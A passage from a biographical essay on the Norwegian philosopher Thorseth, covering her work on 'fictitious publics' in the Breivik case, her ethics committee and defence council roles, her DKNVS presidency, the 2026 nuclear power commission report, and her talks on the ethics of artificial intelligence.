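Thorseth took Sunstein more seriously after 2011. In 2012 she joined an expert group that the European Commission had set up to rethink public life in a digital age. Its members wrote *The Onlife Manifesto*, whose title refers to the idea that people no longer live separate lives online and offline. The resulting book combined the group's work in 2012 with the public's responses in 2013, according to its introduction by Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information. Eight members, including Ess and Thorseth, added short commentaries.

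NTNU's publication register lists Floridi and Thorseth as the book's editors, but her CV and the publisher's citation name only Floridi, so the register is probably wrong. Thorseth contributed the commentary and a longer chapter.

In the commentary, Thorseth described knowledge as a commons and asked whether people have duties towards it as well as rights. On that view, being well informed would be a public matter. The chapter, "On Tolerance and Fictitious Publics", is about a man who had a lot of information but was still badly informed.

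On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then shot 69 at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had written a long manifesto about a supposed Muslim threat to Europe. In it he interviewed himself and claimed to lead an order of knights, which few people believed existed. Thorseth gave a talk on the case at a 2012 conference on secularism and tolerance, and the chapter develops the same theme.

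She began with the British philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between texts that are publicly available and texts that are "publicizable". Any text put on the internet is publicly available, but it is publicizable only if it addresses the world at large, in a form that people can debate without first accepting some authority. Breivik's manifesto was available to anyone with an internet connection, but he never let an opposing view affect his own. Thorseth called the audience of such a text a fictitious public because it looks like a public, but its members have no real exchange with people who think differently.

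For Thorseth, a public is fictitious because of how its members reason, and above all because they don't recognise that they might be mistaken. Whether the order of knights had one member or a thousand makes no difference. A virtual public need not be fictitious, since two people in Second Life can have a real discussion if each can give a genuine yes or no. Thorseth used this procedural test in her thesis on paternalism, and here she applies it to publics.

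One strength of the concept in the Breivik case is that it explains what was wrong with the manifesto as a contribution to debate without relying on a list of forbidden opinions, which liberals find hard to draw up. Someone who fears immigration but is willing to hear the other side belongs to a real public.

It is less clear who else belongs to a fictitious public. Thorseth compared Breivik with Stepan Arkadyevich, the cheerful official in *Anna Karenina* who reads the newspaper that suits his class and changes his opinions much as he changes his hat. She placed Stepan in a real public because choosing what suits one's class requires some relation to a community, whereas Breivik was more or less cut off from any. But Stepan never lets an argument change his mind either, so he also fails if the test is openness to being wrong. If the test is belonging to a community, Breivik is a harder case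 than Thorseth allowed, because he had found one whose members largely agreed with him. He had commented on Norwegian websites critical of Islam, and he copied much of the manifesto from other writers.

She also wrote, mistakenly, that the manifesto was online long before the attacks. Breivik e-mailed it to about a thousand addresses roughly an hour and a half before the bomb went off. The actual timing rather strengthens her case, since he left no time for anyone to answer.

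Thorseth thought that publics of this kind could not exist without digital technology. She borrowed Floridi's term "hyperhistory", the stage at which a society's welfare depends on information technology, and saw Breivik as a grotesque example of it. The earlier case of Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, is evidence against her view. He typed his manifesto in a cabin without electricity and got it into the *Washington Post* in 1995 by threatening to kill more people. The internet made it much easier for Breivik to publish, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for the sort of reasoning Thorseth had in mind.

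The largest doubt is what follows from Thorseth's conclusion that people should not tolerate the fictitious use of public reason. She used "tolerate" in a demanding sense taken from the legal scholar Adeno Addis, for whom tolerating people means engaging with them and not merely leaving them alone. Refusing to tolerate Breivik's manifesto could therefore mean only that nobody owes him a dialogue, not that the manifesto should be censored. That is easy to accept in Breivik's case but harder for a teenager who has read him and is half persuaded, because leaving the teenager alone would confirm the isolation that worried Thorseth. Her earlier remedy, making people argue about contested norms, seems better suited to the teenager, but she doesn't explain in the chapter how it fits with refusing tolerance.

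She returned to the subject in 2016, when she gave a talk at NTNU on whether all published utterances are really public and wrote a chapter on real and fictitious publics for a volume in honour of the philosopher Helge Høibraaten. In 2022 she published the article "Om toleranse og fiktiv offentlighet" ("On tolerance and fictitious publics") in *Salongen*.

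## Public appointments, artificial intelligence and current role

Thorseth writes about how people ought to reason together, and she has spent much of her career on decision-making committees. She joined the first in June 2001, shortly before the Programme for Applied Ethics started.

### Medical ethics and biotechnology

Thorseth sat on the regional committee for medical research ethics in Central Norway for two terms, from 2001 to 2009. Researchers in Norway need approval from such a committee before starting a medical study on people. From 2006 to 2009 she also belonged to the national committee, which now hears appeals against regional decisions. NTNU lists several related posts from those years, including a seat on the board of a regional biobank and the chair of a national network for professional ethics. From 2003 to 2007 she was on the clinical ethics committee at St. Olavs Hospital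 in Trondheim. Clinical committees advise on patient care rather than research, for instance when a family wants to continue a treatment that the doctors think is pointless.

This work raises the question of her thesis in practice. A research committee may reject a study that competent adults would gladly join because it thinks the risk to them is too high. This is paternalism, but not the kind Thorseth defended, because it doesn't make the volunteers better able to decide. The rule that participants must understand the study and may leave at any time comes closer to her idea, because it protects their ability to say no.

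Thorseth later served on the University of Oslo's research ethics committee (2010–13) and was vice-chair of NTNU's from 2014 to 2021. University committees tend to deal more with researchers' conduct, and in 2017 she spoke at the NTNU committee's breakfast seminar on research culture and new ways of cheating.

NTNU also names her as a former member of the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, but gives no dates. In 2019 she co-wrote an article on genetically modified organisms in *EMBO Reports* with eighteen others, including Kristin Halvorsen, a former finance minister who had chaired the board. They proposed tiered regulation, in which a change that could also arise in nature would need a lighter assessment than a gene moved between species. They thought this would encourage innovation and public debate.

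### The Ethical Council for the Defence Sector

Thorseth has been a member of the Ethical Council for the Defence Sector since 2019, the year her doctoral student Cornelia Vikan completed the thesis on the Armed Forces' core values. Council members sometimes write for newspapers together, and in 2022 Thorseth and six co-authors asked whether the Armed Forces needed moral rearmament. They presented the council's view that moral strength training should become as natural there as physical training.

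The comparison with physical training holds in one respect. A soldier at a roadblock may have a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a threat, so any moral thinking has to happen beforehand. But physical exercise works partly by making movements automatic, and an automatic response is dangerous when the situation differs from those practised. Moral training would therefore have to include unfamiliar cases and make soldiers give reasons for their choices.

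In a second article from 2022, Thorseth, Kjersti Fjørtoft and Norunn Kosberg argued for protecting the environment to prevent conflict, which connects her defence work with her work on natural resources. In 2023 Thorseth published "Oppenheimers dilemma" with five others, four of whom had also co-written the article on moral training. The title refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.

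### President of DKNVS

In 2014 Thorseth became a member of the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences and Letters (DKNVS), a learned academy in Trondheim that dates from 1760. She joined its board in 2018 as leader of the humanities class and served two terms as president, or *preses*, from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2025. The presidency was the only paid office on the board, at 50,000 kroner a year.

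Her last foreword, in DKNVS's *Årbok 2025* (2025), is mostly about reorganisation. The board had moved some academy meetings to Trondheim's House of Literature to reach a wider public, and kept others for members in the society's own building. It had also combined the Gunnerus Lecture with the annual ceremony for prizes and new members, and begun making its decisions available to members.

According to the administration's account in the same yearbook, the meetings at the House of Literature drew large audiences but strained the academy's budget, and there was some doubt whether members still had enough chance to talk to each other. The board decided to hold most meetings in 2026 on a smaller scale in its own building, with the lectures still open to everyone. Thorseth wrote that the board had explored merging the academy with the society's foundation, but that this was impossible because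 the academy is a membership association and a foundation has only a board. The administration, however, reported that the board had decided on the merger in 2023 and later reversed the decision.

The hardest issue was probably the Gunnerus Library. DKNVS had given its historic book collection to the state, under NTNU's care and with certain obligations, and by 2025 many people feared that NTNU would close the library. The board responded in writing to the university's library plan, and Thorseth then met the rector. They agreed to talk regularly, and she reported that cooperation was now good. Thorseth and all the other regular board members except one, a lawyer, worked for NTNU. That may have made it easier to get a meeting, but a board with more outsiders might have pressed NTNU harder.

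Thorseth also reported plans for a two-part sustainability prize, with an international award for researchers and a local one for young people. She and five colleagues had already written in the newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2019 that an international prize had been established in Trondheim. DKNVS (2026) recorded in the minutes of a board meeting on 9 February 2026 that work on the rules was continuing, with the youth prize as the priority, and that the society was looking for a partner to help fund the international one. Asta K. Håberg, who had been vice-president under Thorseth, signed the minutes as president.

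### The nuclear power commission

On 21 June 2024 the Norwegian government appointed Thorseth to Kjernekraftutvalget, a twelve-member commission on nuclear power led by Halvorsen. The government asked the commission to examine ethics and public acceptance as well as technology, cost and safety. Norway has run research reactors but has never had a nuclear power plant, and in 1986 its parliament declared nuclear power irrelevant to the country's energy supply. Nuclear power came back under discussion partly because the company Norsk Kjernekraft proposed in November 2023 to build a plant with small reactors in the coastal municipalities of Aure and Heim.

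The commission met 22 times and visited Sweden and Finland, where it saw the Onkalo repository for spent nuclear fuel. It held an online hearing with 29 speakers and received about 60 written submissions. It also invited questions from school classes because it wanted to hear from people who don't usually take part in consultations. Classes from four schools replied.

The commission, Kjernekraftutvalget, delivered its report, *Kjernekraft i Norge?*, on 8 April 2026 as NOU 2026: 4, part of the series of official Norwegian reports. It announced the same day that its members were unanimous on every point. They advised Norway not to aim to become a nuclear power country now, but to set up a national competence project so that it could introduce nuclear power more quickly later. The project would follow costs and technology abroad, prepare rules on where plants and waste could go, and examine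 the ethical questions further.

The main reasons were economic. The commission estimated that nuclear power would cost two to four times the future market price of electricity, and that investment costs would have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent for a plant to break even. A first plant would take at least 20 years, too long to contribute much to the climate targets for 2050. The commission did think that Norway could build and run nuclear plants with low risk to health and the environment if it followed international standards.

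The discussion of ethics in the Norwegian Nuclear Commission's *Summary in English* starts from the limits of risk analysis. Analysts often compare risks by expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000 billion kroner and has a one in a million chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is one million kroner a year, the same as for a small leak that causes a million kroner of damage every year. The commission thought that expected value could not be the main criterion for very unlikely disasters, because the probabilities rest on incomplete data and simplified models. Some events, such as sabotage, don't suit probability calculations at all.

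The commission held that decisions about risk are partly about values, because even a perfect risk analysis would leave open who should bear the risk and how much is acceptable. It also thought that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails to capture some of these values, including fairness between generations. Discounting, the practice of giving future costs less weight the later they occur, illustrates why. The commission used a rate of 5 per cent a year to calculate whether a plant would be profitable. If that rate were applied to harm from waste, damage of 1,000 billion kroner in 500 years would count for about 25 kroner today, compared with about 50 million at 2 per cent. Spent fuel needs safe storage for 100,000 years, so at either rate most of the people it could harm would hardly count. The commission did not put a price on such harm, and it treated responsibility to future generations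 as a separate ethical question.

The commission didn't claim to settle that question. In its view, ethics can clarify which values are at stake and what reasons a political decision needs, but cannot give unambiguous answers. This is close to the modest idea of moral expertise that leaves decisions to citizens. The commission regarded public acceptance as a condition for nuclear power. By acceptance it meant that people trust the process and find it fair, even if some remain opposed. It said municipalities should have real influence at every stage.

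These two concerns can conflict. A municipality might freely agree to host a repository in return for jobs and compensation, but we can't infer from its consent what people living there in a thousand years will want. Those future residents can't take part in the discussion and will get few of the benefits, so a fair local process is not enough. Someone also has to speak for them. Thorseth had worked on that problem for years before she joined the commission.

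Thorseth may have influenced these passages, especially those on public participation, but all twelve members signed the report. They had also heard from other experts, including Terje Aven, who studies risk and uncertainty, and Deborah Oughton, who has written on the ethics of radiation. Thorseth also spoke on these subjects in public. The launch programme (Kjernekraftutvalget, 2026) lists her on the panel about regulation, ethical trade-offs and public support. In May 2025 she gave a talk at NTNU on ethical concerns about nuclear plants. In her abstract, published in the NTNU Energy Transition Initiative's *NTNU Energy Transition Seminar*, she accepts that nuclear energy offers opportunities and names an insufficient basis for decision-making as one concern.

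### Artificial intelligence

Thorseth's work on artificial intelligence consists mainly of talks, interviews and two projects for the Ministry of Defence. None of the publications on her NTNU staff page has artificial intelligence in its title. It is therefore much easier to find out which questions she took up than how she answered them.

In 2019 Thorseth gave several talks on moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. Some philosophers had suggested using drugs. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", software that would learn a person's values and recommend choices that fit them. A shopper who cares about animals could ask it which eggs to buy. One worry is that people who rely on such advice will get better at following instructions but worse at judging for themselves.

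Thorseth's talk at Utrecht University that year was called "Legitimate and illegitimate methods of moral enhancement", which echoes the title of her thesis. In Norway she spoke on "Why (not) use artificial intelligence to improve ourselves morally?" By the standard of her thesis, a program that asked users for reasons and raised objections would be easier to justify than one that only gave verdicts, though she may not have held this view in 2019.

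NTNU's research group on AI, ethics and philosophy brings together the philosophy and computer science departments. Thorseth's CV lists the group's December 2020 meeting, "Artificial Intelligence for better cognition, better morality or better choices?", among the events she organised. She also gave a talk about the group at a colloquium in April 2024.

In 2020, NTNU carried out the first defence project with the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics, on digital threats and the ethical basis of algorithms in the defence sector. In 2021 Thorseth spoke about "6 threats and a dilemma" at a meeting on the same subject. She was then a partner in a second project, on the ethics of digital competence, with the peace research institute PRIO. Greg Reichberg led the team at PRIO that wrote the report.

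That report described the Norwegian military as rapidly becoming a digital force and recommended that ethical reflection be part of the change, from designing systems to training the people who use them. It covered threats including AI-assisted cyberattacks, unmanned attacks on undersea infrastructure, and disinformation aimed at a population that does much of its daily business online. Its main recommendation was a national advisory forum on the ethics of military AI.

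Norway already had an ethical council for defence, and Thorseth was a member, so the case for another forum depends on what it would add. It could include engineers who know how targeting systems fail, and it could review systems before the military buys them. If it only gave general advice, it would largely repeat the council's work. PRIO doesn't name Thorseth in its account of the report, so the recommendation belongs to the project as a whole.

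Her later talks connect AI with her older interest in democracy. She spoke on "Emotional response to disinformation and deep fakes: a threat to democracy" in 2022 and "AI as a threat to democracy across defence and civilian sectors" in 2023. Deepfakes are synthetic recordings in which real people seem to say or do things that never happened. She also gave two interviews on AI in 2023, one of them in connection with the appointment of a new minister for digitalisation. The other, by Pernille Soland, had the headline "Kunstig intelligens: en ny type vesen" ("Artificial intelligence: a new type of being"). Editors usually write headlines, so this one may not reflect Thorseth's own view.

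By 2024 she was speaking about AI to varied audiences. NTNU's *Lederkvaliteter når Kunstig Intelligens(KI) er «innført.»* (2024) announced a talk on the qualities leaders need once an organisation has "introduced" AI. At another event she asked whether public bodies such as NTNU should become "copilot ready", a reference to Microsoft's AI assistant. She also joined a panel on where Silicon Valley's leadership in AI would take everyone else.

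In 2025 Thorseth gave a guest lecture titled "AI and surveillance capitalism – a threat to democracy?" at the University of Tartu in Estonia. "Surveillance capitalism" is the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model in which companies collect data on what people do and sell predictions of what they will do next. Thorseth gave another talk that year, titled "Human-AI interaction in Democratic Decision Making".

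A third, "Making sense of autonomous agency in human-AI interaction?", was for a conference on the enactive approach, the theory that minds arise from a living body's interactions with its surroundings. Enactivists call a system autonomous if it produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. In Thorseth's early writing, an autonomous person is someone who forms her own views and can refuse. Engineers often call a machine autonomous if it can work without supervision, so a drone could be autonomous in their sense but not in the other two.

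### Current role

Thorseth remains active, though her recent record includes more talks and committee work than research articles. As of August 2026, the newest publications on her NTNU staff page were two editorials for *Etikk i praksis* and a chapter with Hilde Bjørkhaug on animal welfare in a sustainable food system, all from 2024. She signed the nuclear commission's report in April 2026.

Thorseth's staff page is unreliable on her current positions. In August 2026 it still listed her as president of DKNVS, almost eight months after her term had ended, and as deputy head of research and innovation in her department, a post her CV dates to 2021–2025. Other NTNU pages confirm her two main positions, professor and director of NTNU's *Programme for Applied Ethics (PAE)*. The programme gave her both titles in February 2026, and NTNU still did so in the programme's staff list in June.
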